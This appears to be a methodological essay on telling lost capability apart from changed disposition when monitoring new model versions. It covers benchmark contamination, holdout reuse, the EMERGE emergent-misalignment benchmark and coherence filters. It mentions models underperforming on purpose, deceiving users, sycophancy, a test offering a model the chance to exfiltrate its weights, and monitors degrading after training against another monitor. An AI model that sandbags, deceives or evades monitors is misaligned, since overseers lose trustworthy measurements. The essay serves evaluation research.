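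At Anthropic, three faults were in the systems that serve the model. The first, starting on August 5, sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of the model's requests at first, but the share grew after a routine change on August 29 and reached 16% in the worst hour on August 31. The second occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious syntax errors into programs. The third was in the step that picks the next word. The model had calculated which words were most probable, but a shortcut in the software sometimes dropped the most probable one.

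Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and releases them to a small group first. These checks missed the degradation that users were reporting. The company says this was because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes and the evaluations were too noisy. User reports were also hard to tell from the usual complaints, and the company didn't open an investigation until late August. It fixed the problem by correcting the routing and withdrawing the faulty code. It didn't have to retrain the models, because their weights had been fine.

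In the first few days after a bad drop, a developer hardly needs to know the cause if it can undo the last change. OpenAI and Anthropic both began in much the same way, by going back to something that had worked before. But a rollback only restores the old version, and the developer presumably wants to release an improved one eventually, which requires knowing the cause. If OpenAI had trained another version with the same mixture of rewards, it would probably have got another sycophantic model. Anthropic could have adjusted its rewards for months without fixing a routing error.

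In the running example of the 1,000 questions, a wrong diagnosis would lead the developer to choose the wrong training. Suppose the later version has lost ability, so that it can answer 765 of the questions instead of 900, and the developer mistakes its lower score for sycophancy. Training the model to resist pressure from users would not restore any of the 135 lost answers, and it could make the model repeat its wrong answers when users correct them. If instead the model can still answer 900 questions but gives up about a quarter of those answers under pressure, teaching it more facts would let it answer more questions but would not make it any less likely to give in.

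Mistaking a changed disposition for lost skill is probably more dangerous than the reverse. If a model has started to deceive users, it makes sense to restrict what it can do while someone finds out why, and extra training in the skills it seems to lack could make matters worse. Lost skill can also be dangerous, as in a model that gives medical advice, but the developer can usually restore the skill or keep the model away from the affected tasks without worrying about what else the model might do.

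Neither incident shows a capability set working as intended. OpenAI lacked the alignment score, and Anthropic's benchmarks were not sensitive enough. Both companies learned of the problem largely from users' reactions. The incidents support the premise about remedies and also show that an evaluator needs working tests of both kinds.

### Capability can be measured separately

Running a capability test beside an alignment test is easy, but it is harder to know whether the test measures only capability. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports a study that ran MMLU on every checkpoint it tested for emergent misalignment. Gupta and colleagues recommend that researchers who modify a model report its results on MMLU and MT-Bench before and after, along with the coherence of its answers.

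Researchers disagree about which tests measure capability and which measure alignment. Gupta and colleagues recommend MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations scored by a judge model, as a check on capability, but Ren and colleagues list it as an alignment benchmark because its scoring follows human preferences. Ren and colleagues also list GPQA as a safety benchmark, since researchers use it to study how people might supervise systems that know more than they do, while Jagadeesh and colleagues use it simply as a science test. MT-Bench correlated 78.7% with the general capability score and GPQA 77.7%, which favours counting both as capability tests.

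Instruction following is harder to classify as capability or alignment. A model that ignores a length limit may be unable to count words, or it may no longer be trying to comply. Evaluators can avoid much of this ambiguity by choosing tasks that have a clear right answer and give the model no evident reason to answer differently. They can't remove all of it, because a capability score reflects a model's ability only if the model does its best, and a model could underperform on purpose.

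Another objection is that the usual tests are too narrow. Wang and colleagues combined MMLU and GPQA into one capability score, and they caution that the two tests measure static knowledge, not planning or tool use. They compared this score with success on 40 customer-service tasks that an agent had to complete over several turns. The correlation was 0.60, which leaves nearly two thirds of the variation in the models' rankings unexplained. An agent could get worse at carrying out a plan while its MMLU score stayed the same, and an evaluator who relied on MMLU would wrongly suspect a change in disposition. Capability tests are still worth running, but this is a good reason to match their tasks to the skills that the alignment tests require.

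Ren and colleagues instead favour safety benchmarks that are independent of capability by design, as the calibration term of the Brier score is when separated from the rest of the score. They observe that researchers have often proposed controlling for capability, for example by holding the model constant, but that later work has tended to drop the controls. Early research on how well image classifiers handle corrupted pictures used measures that adjusted for general ability, and follow-up studies gradually stopped using them. If every alignment test were independent of capability, a separate capability set would be redundant.

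This is worth doing where possible, but R-Judge shows what can go wrong. Wang and colleagues scored the models' verdicts in several ways, including balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to recognising safe and unsafe records, and specificity, the share of safe records that a model correctly calls safe. Balanced accuracy had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, while specificity had a correlation of just 0.16. That makes specificity look like the better measure of something other than knowledge, but a model can get a perfect score on it by calling every record safe, including the unsafe ones.

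The benchmark's official measure has the opposite flaw. It is the F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model finds with the share of its warnings that are correct. If π is the proportion of records that are unsafe, a model that answers "unsafe" every time gets

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

With 52.7% unsafe records, this comes to 0.690. Five of the 21 models scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Removing the influence of knowledge from a score doesn't help if a model can still score well by giving the same answer to everything. Telling safe from unsafe actions takes some understanding, so a test of it will probably always depend partly on capability. It is simpler to measure capability as well. Controls are also less likely to fall out of use in monitoring than in published research, because one team runs the tests and can make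 the capability set a fixed part of the procedure.

The remaining practical problem is noticing a loss. After the faults of 2025, Anthropic developed evaluations that could better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and said it would continuously test the systems its users reach. The following spring, when users complained about Claude Code, neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems at first. The three changes that caused them had affected different users at different times. Anthropic found the harm done by the 100-word limit by removing lines from the system prompt to see what each one did. It now plans to run a broad suite of evaluations for each model whenever it changes that prompt.

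## What the capability tasks cover and what they are held out from

A capability set is useful only if its score falls when the model loses ability. Developers can accidentally spoil a set by training on the answers, giving the model practice in the same subject, using the scores to choose between versions, or publishing the tasks. People call a set "held out" when it avoids any one of these, so an evaluator has to ask which ones it avoids.

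### Answers in the training data

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that developers widely used to report progress. Each task comes from a fault that someone reported and fixed in one of 12 public Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and it passes if its own fix satisfies tests that it can't see. OpenAI published the set in August 2024 but has stopped reporting scores on it, and explains why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

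The fault reports and their fixes are public, and many developers train models on public code. To find out what models remembered, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. In the published examples, GPT-5.2 produced the official fix after seeing a fragment of the report, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited details of the fix when given only the task's ID. Researchers call this contamination, and it meant that a high score could reflect memory as well as skill.

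Engineers in the audit also examined 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests required a function with a particular name that the task description never mentioned. Flaws like this helped expose the contamination, because GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, it recalled the name of a required parameter from the release notes of a later version of the software.

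About 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the set, are flawed. A model that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%, which left little room for real improvement. The research organisation Epoch AI now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* results page "Flawed".

In monitoring, contamination makes a loss of skill look smaller than it is. Let *m* be the share of tasks whose answers the model remembers and *s* the share of the others that it can solve by skill. Then

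score = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *s*

If a model remembers 40% of the answers and its skill falls by 10 points, its score falls by only 6. The evaluator may then attribute a lower score on the alignment tests to a change in disposition when the cause is lost skill. Remembered answers can hide the loss completely if they get into the training data between two versions. Suppose the first version remembers nothing and solves 70% of the tasks, while the next remembers 40% of the answers and can solve only half of the remaining tasks. Both score 70%. The evaluator could also make the opposite mistake and see lost skill where there is none, since fine-tuning might erase remembered answers and leave the skill intact.

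### Practice in the same subject

A developer can keep every test question out of training and still train the model on thousands of similar ones. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to stop models from becoming broadly misaligned after training on harmful advice. They first trained a model on documents describing AI systems that misbehave only in a special mode, named by an invented word. They later fine-tuned the model on harmful medical, financial and sports advice while telling it that it was in that mode, and tested it without the word.

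Between these two stages, every model trained on 200,000 ordinary conversations, including 50,000 GPQA-style science questions and 100,000 chats that emphasised following instructions precisely. The capability tests at the end included GPQA Diamond and IFEval, which checks whether replies obey instructions that a program can verify. If the first stage had damaged a model's scientific knowledge, the practice could have repaired it for GPQA-style questions and left other damage in place. The comparison between models is still fair because they all had the same practice, but these two scores are weak evidence about subjects they had not practised.

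In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a model both for giving harmful advice and for following formatting instructions. Its ability to follow instructions rose steadily during training, as one would expect. An evaluator who tested only that ability would have reported a gain in capability even if the model's other skills had declined.

The simplest remedy is to report results on the trained subject separately. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, trained models on legal and medical material and reported results on legal and medical tasks separately from results on general skills. They also found that the subject of the training data is a poor predictor of which skills will decline. When they replaced the legal data with general-purpose data, some skills declined less and others more.

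### Wear from repeated use

A secret set of tasks also becomes less reliable as developers use it to make decisions. Suppose a developer tests 20 candidate versions on 1,000 questions, and each version has a true accuracy of 80%. Chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. The best of 20 independent scores would on average be about 82.4%. If the developer releases that version and later tests it on new questions, its score will probably fall by more than two points, although it has lost nothing. (Versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the bias would usually be smaller than this.)

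Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes repeatedly splitting the questions into two parts, choosing the winner on one part and measuring it on the other.

If the developer fixes the 20 candidates in advance, it is easy to correct for the number of attempts. It is harder when each result influences what the developer tries next. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, analysed this case by counting what the developer could have learned from the set. If all the results so far can be written down in *k* bits, there are at most 2ᵏ possible sets of results, each leading to its own choice of next version. Let *β* be the chance that the set gives a misleading score for any one version chosen in advance. Then

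chance of a misleading score for the next version ≤ 2ᵏ × *β*

Each additional bit doubles the limit, so a set lasts longer if evaluators reveal less about the results. One method from Dwork and colleagues compares a result on the training data with the corresponding result on the held-out set. If the two are close, the developer learns only that. If not, the developer gets a figure with random noise added. Another of their methods relies on failures being rare.

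An evaluator could apply the same idea by telling the training team only whether each version's capability score stayed within an agreed range. Twenty versions could produce about a million different sequences of passes and failures, but only 211 of those sequences have two or fewer failures. If no more than two versions fail, the team therefore learns much less about the questions than it would from 20 exact scores.

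Researchers disagree about how much this wear matters in practice. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) notes that it can affect a hidden test set even without contamination, but also cites reassuring evidence. When researchers rebuilt well-known image-recognition tests with new pictures, accuracy shifted but the progress from model to model largely remained. A review of more than 100 competitions on the data-science website Kaggle found little sign of severe overfitting. According to *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), one possible reason is that tests with many possible answers are harder to exploit by chance. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), however, warns that published differences in performance can come purely from randomness or this kind of overfitting.

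The reassuring studies mostly concern rankings of different models. An evaluator monitoring one model looks for changes of a few points between very similar versions, so a bias of one or two points matters more.

The usual remedy is to replace the tasks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends keeping a private test set and regularly refreshing benchmarks with new examples. An evaluator can also divide a large stock of tasks into batches and retire each batch after a few uses. The supply is practically unlimited if a program can write the tasks, and *RefusalBench* (2025) generates new ones for each evaluation. Writing tasks by program is easy for arithmetic but much harder for historical facts.

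New tasks may be harder or easier than the old ones, so scores on this month's batch aren't comparable with scores on last month's. To compare two versions of the model, the evaluator has to run both on the new batch, which is possible only if the developer has kept the earlier one's weights and settings.

### Public and private tasks

Once tasks are public, a developer may train on them without knowing it, because copies of the questions and answers spread to other websites. OpenAI advises people who publish tests to protect them with passwords. It advises developers to filter out training data that contains canary strings, which are distinctive text that marks a document as test material. Developers can also prepare a model for a particular test once it is public, and a model may recognise a well-known test and behave differently on it.

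Keeping a task set private prevents outsiders from checking it for mistakes. Three experts reviewed each candidate task for SWE-bench Verified before its release, and many faulty tasks still got through. A team that writes its own private tasks should expect similar mistakes and set aside time to look for them.

Thede and colleagues built CapTrack from 28 existing public benchmarks. They argue that a comprehensive new benchmark would take too much work and that benchmarks go out of date quickly. Because the benchmarks are public, models may have already seen some of the questions. CapTrack compares each retrained model with the original, so answers that both models remember don't create a false difference, but they can make a real loss look smaller. For monitoring, it probably makes sense to use public benchmarks to cover many capabilities and a smaller private set to check important conclusions.

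### Held-out alignment tests and held-out monitors

Evaluators also hold out alignment tests to check whether good behaviour carries over to situations not covered in training. O'Brien and colleagues used 280 new questions about the kinds of advice they had trained the models on, and six tests of broader misbehaviour. In one of the six, someone offers to let the model smuggle out its own weights if it runs a malicious command. Models that had learned about the special mode from a mixture of documents gave harmful advice in 21% of cases, against 49% for the comparison model. On the broader tests the rates were 17% and 41%. These tests measure disposition, so the researchers still needed a separate capability set.

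A monitor checks a model's output or internal activity for signs of misbehaviour. It may be another language model that reads the text, or a probe, which is a small classifier applied to the model's internal activity. Developers sometimes train a model to avoid being flagged by one monitor while keeping a second monitor out of training, hoping the second will catch what the first misses.

Recent experiments suggest that keeping a monitor out of training doesn't guarantee that it will go on working. After researchers trained a small model against one monitor, other monitors that had played no part in the training sometimes became worse at telling cheating from honest work. This was partly because the model's writing changed, both when it cheated and when it did not. Some of the other monitors became better, and it was hard to predict which ones would. The experiments used one model and one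 kind of programming task, so they can't show how common the problem is.

Capability tasks with stored answers are less vulnerable, because an exact-match program rejects a wrong number however the model argues for it. However, a retrained model may start writing answers in a form the program can't read, as GPT-4 apparently did when it put quotation marks around its code. Capability tasks that depend on a judge model are more vulnerable, since the judge, like a monitor, has to interpret what the model writes.

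### What a general basket misses

Many evaluators would begin with a small set of tests covering general knowledge, arithmetic and instruction following. These tests take little compute, and a seriously damaged model will probably do worse on at least one of them.

O'Brien and colleagues used eight benchmarks to make sure that lost ability did not explain the differences in misalignment. Besides GPQA Diamond and IFEval, they ran MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU; GSM8K, which contains school arithmetic problems; AIME 2025, a mathematics competition; PopQA, which tests factual recall, including obscure facts; PIQA, which tests common sense about physical objects; and CUTE, which tests spelling and the handling of individual letters.

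All the models scored within a narrow band on most of the eight benchmarks. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that a catastrophic loss of ability is not an obvious explanation for their results. That seems right, given that the rate of misaligned answers fell by more than half. But none of the benchmarks was designed to test foreign languages or long conversations, even though one set of models had trained on advice written in German.

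Thede and colleagues cover much more, with over 14,000 test items. They divide a model's behaviour into three groups:

- CAN is what the model can do under ideal prompting, such as recalling facts, reasoning and working in several languages.
- WILL is what it does by default, including how readily it answers, how much information it gives and how long its replies are.
- HOW is how reliably it carries out instructions, uses tools, keeps to a format and remembers commitments over a conversation.

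CAN corresponds closely to capability and WILL to disposition. HOW covers skills such as instruction following, which don't fit neatly under either. The division applies to how a test is scored, not to its questions. CapTrack uses GSM8K in all three groups. For CAN it counts correct answers, for WILL it counts refusals of these harmless questions, and for HOW it checks whether the model puts its answer into a required data format.

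| Skill | Small basket | O'Brien and colleagues | Thede and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| School arithmetic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Instruction following | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Advanced mathematics | No | Yes | Yes |
| Common sense | No | Yes | Yes |
| Spelling | No | Yes | No |
| Programming | No | No | Yes |
| Foreign languages | No | No | Yes |
| Tool use | No | No | Yes |
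| Long conversations and documents | No | No | Yes |

One of their results shows why wider coverage is useful. After training on legal data, a Qwen model with 80 billion parameters gained 0.4% on MMLU-Pro and 0.7% on IFEval, but its score for multilingual robustness fell by 16.4%. An evaluator who ran only a small set of tests like the first two would have concluded that the model had lost nothing. These are relative changes, so a score of 75% would have fallen to about 63%.

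An average can hide a loss of this size. If one of 28 benchmarks falls by 16.4% and the others stay the same, the average falls by 0.6%, which is too little to count even as a minor loss on CapTrack's scale. Thede and colleagues found that models whose overall average had barely changed often showed substantial losses in particular groups of skills. They also found a median absolute correlation of only 0.21 between changes in different skills, far lower than the correlation Ren and colleagues found between capability benchmarks when they compared different models. The comparison is rough, because CapTrack also measures things like style, but it suggests that retraining can damage one skill without affecting the others.

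A model can also improve on one benchmark while getting worse at something else. In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) trained copies of Mistral 7B, a small open model, on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Each copy had a different value of *β*, a setting that Pollanen treats as how strongly training pushes the model to follow the preferences. The logic test measured how much more probable the right answer was than a wrong one under the model, so a score above zero meant that the model favoured the right answer. Accuracy on GSM8K was highest at *β* = 0.02, but the logic score there was −0.02, down from +0.15 at *β* = 0.012.

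This is weak evidence by itself. Pollanen calls the logic score at that point strongly negative, but −0.02 is barely below zero. The score also averages only three questions, and near some settings it changed sign when Pollanen repeated the training with a different random seed. The scores for the separate questions are more instructive. When *β* was 0.01, the model favoured the wrong answer to two of the three questions, but the average was still positive, at +0.04, because the scores were +2.38, −0.62 and −1.62.

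### Matching the tasks to the alignment test

No set can cover every skill, so an evaluator should start with the skills that the alignment tests require. In the running example, the capability set should contain factual questions similar in subject and difficulty to the original 1,000, with no pressure from the user. Scores on competition mathematics would be weak evidence of whether the model still knows the facts.

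Suppose an evaluator tests the legal model for sycophancy in several languages and finds that it now gives in to users more often in some of them. Its scores on the English tests of knowledge and instruction following are steady, so the evaluator concludes that its disposition has changed. But the model may simply have become worse at those languages, and only a capability test in the same languages could show this.

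Capability tasks can also be too similar to the alignment test. A model trained on harmful medical advice may answer medical exam questions wrongly because it has lost knowledge or because it now tends to mislead people about medicine. If its scores fall only in medicine, either explanation is possible. Capability tasks should require the same skills as the alignment test without prompting the same misbehaviour, and the evaluator should include some tasks from unrelated subjects for comparison.

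### Tasks that are too easy or too hard

A task that a model almost always gets right has little chance of revealing a loss, and so does one that it almost always gets wrong. A standard model from educational testing shows why. If *θ* is the model's ability and *b* is the difficulty of a task, then

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *θ*))

Suppose the model's ability *θ* falls by 0.5. Its accuracy falls from 50% to about 38% on tasks it used to get right half the time, but only from 98% to about 97% on tasks it almost always got right, and from 2% to about 1% on tasks it almost always got wrong. Scores near 0% or 100% also vary less by chance, which makes up for some of the difference, but detecting a small loss equally well still takes roughly 13 times as many tasks at 98% as at 50%.

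Multiple-choice questions have a higher floor. With four options, a model that guesses will get about 25% right, so forgetting can't push a score near 25% much lower. The faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified have a similar effect, because a task that rejects correct solutions can't show that a model has stopped producing them.

A capability set therefore needs tasks of varied difficulty, including many that the current version gets right some of the time. Combining GSM8K with AIME 2025, as O'Brien and colleagues did, is one way to cover a wide range of difficulty in mathematics. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) describes a method that needs fewer tasks. After each answer, the method updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the unused task that should reveal most about that ability. According to the survey, choosing informative tasks doesn't by itself make the final score reliable,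 and researchers need to record which tasks they chose and check that these still cover the intended skills.

If evaluators keep only the tasks that the earlier version got right, since these are the ones a later version could lose, they may see a loss of ability where there is none. Some of the earlier version's correct answers were lucky, and the later version won't have the same luck, so its score will fall below 100% even if its ability hasn't changed. Evaluators can avoid this by using one batch of tasks to find the right level of difficulty and another to compare the two versions.

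## Comparing capability and alignment scores between versions

Once an evaluator has run both kinds of test on two versions, there are two changes to compare. Each score may have fallen or held steady, where "steady" means that any change is too small to tell from chance. That gives four combinations:

| Capability | Alignment | What this suggests | What it leaves open | What to test next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
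| Steady | Steady | Little has changed in the areas tested | Changes in other skills or behaviours; changes that cancel out | A wider range of behaviours |
| Steady | Fallen | The model's disposition has changed | Loss of a skill missing from the capability set; a scoring fault | Capability tasks closer to the alignment questions that went wrong |
| Fallen | Steady | The model has lost ability but behaves as before | Lost ability hiding a change in disposition | How often the model attempts harmful tasks, whether or not it succeeds |
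| Fallen | Fallen | Lost ability explains some or all of the lower alignment score | Whether disposition has changed as well | Whether the later version can still answer the questions it now gets wrong |

Steady capability and alignment scores are reassuring only about what the tests cover. Many researchers test for emergent misalignment with the same eight open-ended questions. When Domingues and colleagues put these questions to models fine-tuned on insecure code, the average rate of misaligned answers was 0.00, but the same models had become more likely to stereotype people on a separate discrimination test.

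If a new version scores lower on capability but about the same on alignment, its behaviour may have changed as well as its ability. When the alignment test counts completed harmful tasks, as AgentHarm does, the model may be attempting more of them but failing more often. In a test of factual answers under pressure, either the questions didn't need the lost knowledge or the model now changes its remaining answers less often.

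The hardest case is when both scores fall. The sizes of the two changes and some further measurements help explain it.

### What EMERGE measures

The EMERGE benchmark includes several of those measurements. Domingues and colleagues count fine-tuning as causing emergent misalignment only if misaligned behaviour increases on questions outside the subject of the training data, the misaligned content also lies outside that subject, and lost capability is not the cause.

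The benchmark has 3,202 test items, about 400 for each of eight behaviours. Hallucination, sycophancy, deception and discrimination are reference-defined, meaning the judge compares the model's answer with a correct answer or a known fact. Dangerous content, abusive content, anti-human sentiment and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons are refusal-defined, meaning a refusal counts as aligned and stays in the total. When a model refuses to answer a factual question, the judge has no answer to compare, so Domingues and colleagues leave the refusal out of the misalignment rate and report the change in refusals separately.

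Eight open models were each fine-tuned separately on thirteen datasets, including insecure code and incorrect legal, financial and scientific advice, which produced 104 fine-tuned copies. Each copy was compared with the model it came from, with ten answers sampled for every question.

Before each comparison, Domingues and colleagues removed the test items that shared a subject with the training data. For example, they didn't ask a model trained on insecure code to write malware, because a harmful answer might only show that the model had learned its training task. GPT-5 sorted the items into 15 subject categories, and the researchers reviewed every label. The rule removed less than 3% of the items for eight of the thirteen datasets, and about half for three datasets that cover many subjects. The researchers dropped a behaviour from a dataset's results if fewer than 100 items remained for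 it.

Excluding answers on the training subject can change misalignment rates considerably. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) studied why narrow training affects behaviour so broadly, and had a judge check the subject of each answer instead of each question. In one experiment, two fine-tuned models had misalignment rates of 33.7% and 33.3%, which fell to 22.6% and 20.9% without the answers on the training subject. About a third of the apparently broad misalignment came from the narrow task itself, and the correction widened the gap between the models from 0.4 to 1.7 percentage points.

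EMERGE measures capability with 500 multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Challenge, 200 arithmetic problems from GSM8K and 200 instruction-following tasks from IFEval. Domingues and colleagues average the changes in the three scores between versions, in percentage points. If capability has fallen by more than five points and misalignment has risen, they flag the result as possibly confounded, meaning that lost ability may be mixed up with changed behaviour. The flag doesn't correct the misalignment score.

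The capability average excludes any test whose subject was covered by the training data. For example, after fine-tuning on misaligned answers to mathematics problems, the models' GSM8K scores fell by an average of 22.6 points, but the capability average doesn't include this drop.

Averaging over many fine-tuned copies can also hide a large loss in one of them. Harmful training lowered capability by 1.36 points on average, but training on incorrect legal advice lowered it by 5.5 points overall and by 10.6 points on the multiple-choice questions. An evaluator comparing successive versions should apply the five-point rule to each version separately.

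### The same rise from different starting points

Some models behave badly fairly often before fine-tuning. The deception test pressures a model to deny a fact, and the original models did so in 40% to 70% of their answers. Every original model gave anti-human answers less than 1% of the time. A rate that starts at 70% can rise by at most 30 points, far less than one that starts near zero.

Domingues and colleagues therefore divide each rise by the room that was left for it. If *r* is the rate of misaligned answers before fine-tuning and *r′* is the rate afterwards, then

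shift = (*r′* − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

A rise in the misalignment rate from 0.10 to 0.27 gives a shift of 0.17 / 0.90, or about 0.19. The same 17-point rise from 0.60 to 0.77 gives 0.17 / 0.40, or 0.425. A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means every answer counted in the rate is now misaligned.

This scaling can reverse the order of two models. Fine-tuning raised the deception rate of Gemma-3-12B by 35.3 points on average and that of Ministral-3-14B by 27.3 points. Ministral started from a higher rate, so its normalised shift was larger (0.641 against 0.587). A developer who wants to know how many more deceptive answers users will get needs the difference in points. The normalised shift is more useful for comparing behaviours that start from very different rates, and Domingues and colleagues publish both measures.

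The scale is also asymmetric, since a rise from 0.50 to 0.90 is a shift of 0.8 but a fall from 0.90 to 0.50 is a shift of −4. Plain differences are easier to read when a new version might be better or worse than the last.

### Four models and their capability losses

The aggregate score for a model is the average of its shifts over the behaviours and datasets that remain after the exclusions. These are the results for four of the eight models:

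| Model | Shift in misalignment | Capability (points) | Coherent answers (points) | Refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.67 | −23.0 | −6.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 | −2.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 | +2.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.85 | −16.7 | +3.8 |

Domingues and colleagues acknowledge that part of Ministral-3-14B's shift may reflect lost ability. This is plausible for hallucination, where the judge checks for factual errors. It is a poor explanation for the shift of 0.644 in abusive content, because forgetting facts would not obviously make a model insult people. Fine-tuning may have weakened the model's earlier safety training, but that would still be a change in disposition.

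Gemma-3-4B lost nearly as much capability as Ministral but shifted much less. Domingues and colleagues take this as a sign that lost capability can't fully explain the shifts. The comparison is loose because the two models come from different developers and may respond differently to the same damage.

Gemma-3-12B, a larger model from the same family, is a closer comparison. The two Gemma models shifted by practically the same total amount, although the larger one lost no capability, so a shift of this size can occur without any measured loss. But hallucination rose more in the smaller model (0.271 against 0.200), as one would expect if it had lost knowledge. Its sycophancy barely changed (0.005, against 0.116 in the larger model), which is harder to reconcile with the idea that a model that has lost knowledge will repeat whatever the user claims.

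Qwen3-8B's capability score rose slightly, so the three capability tests provide no evidence that lost ability caused its shift. Yet its share of coherent answers fell by 26.5 points, more than any other model's. A capability test can easily miss this kind of damage. EMERGE scores ARC-Challenge by the probability the model gives to each option, so the model doesn't have to write anything and could become much worse at writing a paragraph while keeping its score.

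Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed, with a shift of 0.001 and a capability change of +0.2 points. Domingues and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning may have had less effect on this model. They fine-tuned every model by training small additions to certain parts of the network, and Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design in which most layers lack one of those parts. Its results are therefore weaker evidence than they would normally be that it resists emergent misalignment.

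### When fewer answers are coherent

EMERGE and most similar studies use a coherence filter to drop unintelligible answers before calculating the misalignment rate. The judge scores coherence from 0 to 100, and only answers above 50 count. Nadaf explains that a judge looking for text that endorses harm may give incoherent text a bad alignment score because it doesn't reject harm either. Without the filter, the misalignment rate would rise whenever a model became less fluent.

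The filter causes a different problem if the number of coherent answers changes between versions. Suppose, with invented figures, that an evaluator collects 1,000 answers from each version:

| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent answers | 900 | 400 |
| Coherent and misaligned answers | 90 | 60 |
| Misaligned share of coherent answers | 10% | 15% |
| Misaligned share of all answers | 9% | 6% |

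The misaligned share of coherent answers rose from 10% to 15%, although the later version gave a third fewer harmful answers. The share rose because the total number of coherent answers fell by a larger proportion than the number of harmful ones. An evaluator who saw only the two percentages would probably conclude that the model had become more inclined to do harm.

Dividing by all 1,000 answers makes the later version look better than the earlier one, but this can be just as misleading because it treats the later version's 600 incoherent answers as evidence of good behaviour. If the model had answered coherently, anywhere from none to all of those 600 might have been misaligned, so the later version's true share of misaligned answers could be anything from 6% to 66%. The same reasoning gives a range of 9% to 19% for the earlier version. The ranges overlap, so the figures don't establish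 that alignment changed in either direction.

Nadaf ran into this problem when measuring misalignment as a share of all answers. He added a pattern associated with a reckless persona to the internal activity of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had not been fine-tuned to misbehave. Misalignment rose as he strengthened the pattern, reaching 45.4% at the top of the planned range, where 98.1% of answers were coherent. One step beyond that range, the misalignment rate was 5.4%, but only 4.7% of answers were coherent.

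The model had mostly stopped producing readable text, and 87.4% of its remaining coherent answers were misaligned, so those rates alone give a false impression of recovery. (The published figures don't multiply exactly, since 87.4% of 4.7% is 4.1%, but the discrepancy is too small to matter here.) EMERGE divides by coherent answers only, so its rate wouldn't have fallen in this way, but it can rise as it does in the invented example.

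The effect of the coherence filter varies between experiments. In the main comparison of Nadaf's fine-tuned models, every answer passed, so the filter made no difference. In EMERGE, the coherent share fell for all eight models, though by only 0.1 points for Qwen3.8-27B.

Domingues and colleagues checked whether losing different questions from the two versions had distorted their results. They recalculated every shift using only the questions that had scores for both the original and the fine-tuned model, and the new shifts correlated perfectly with the old ones. This is good evidence that the choice of questions didn't drive the pattern of results, but weaker evidence about the size of the shifts, because two sets of numbers can correlate perfectly even if one is consistently higher. There may also be a bias within questions, since each had ten answers and the ones that remained coherent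 may not be typical of what the model would otherwise have said.

Refusals have the same effect when evaluators leave them out of the total. Suppose a model gives 100 misaligned answers and 900 good ones, and a later version refuses 500 of the questions it used to answer well. The misalignment rate rises from 10% to 20%, even though the 100 misaligned answers are the same. Evaluators should therefore publish the numbers of coherent, refused and misaligned answers along with the rate.

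Errors can also come from how the judge's scores are read. Nadaf had considered reading each score from the probabilities of the judge's first token (a token is the unit of text a model writes at each step). This works only if the judge writes a number such as 85 as one token. His judge wrote it digit by digit, so the software would have recorded 85 as 8. Every answer would have failed the coherence filter without the program reporting an error. Nadaf found the problem in a trial run before scoring any answers.

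Nadaf also found that the judge gave only ten different alignment scores across 2,100 answers from fine-tuned models, and more than four fifths of the answers got either 20 or 30. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30, so the result depended largely on which of these two scores the judge tended to give. Nadaf used the change in the average alignment score as the main measure for that experiment. An evaluator comparing two versions can look at the full distribution of scores to see whether a higher misalignment rate reflects a real shift or many small moves across the threshold.

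### Harmless training as a comparison

Fine-tuning changes a model whatever the training data contains. To isolate the effect of harmful answers, researchers also train a matched benign control, a copy of the model fine-tuned on the same prompts with harmless answers. If both copies change equally, the harmful answers did not cause the change.

Twelve of the thirteen datasets in EMERGE have a harmlessly trained control. On the four reference-defined behaviours, where lost knowledge is most likely to look like misalignment, the average shift was 0.261 after harmful training and −0.023 after harmless training. The harmfully trained copies lost 1.36 points of capability on average, and the controls gained 0.14. Domingues and colleagues argue that this 1.5-point difference in capability is too small to explain such a large difference in behaviour.

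The control for the remaining dataset, insecure code, is poorly matched. It contains secure code but shares less than 5% of its prompts with the harmful version. Ministral-3-14B had a shift of 0.275 after training on the secure code, while none of the other controls had a shift above 0.090. Some of Ministral's misalignment after training on insecure code may therefore come from training on code in general.

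Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) give a cleaner example in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They wanted to tell which checkpoints need a full behavioural test without running one on every checkpoint. They found a direction in the model's internal activity for each of seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and sycophancy. Each direction is the difference between the original model's average activity under instructions that encouraged the trait and its average activity under instructions that opposed it.

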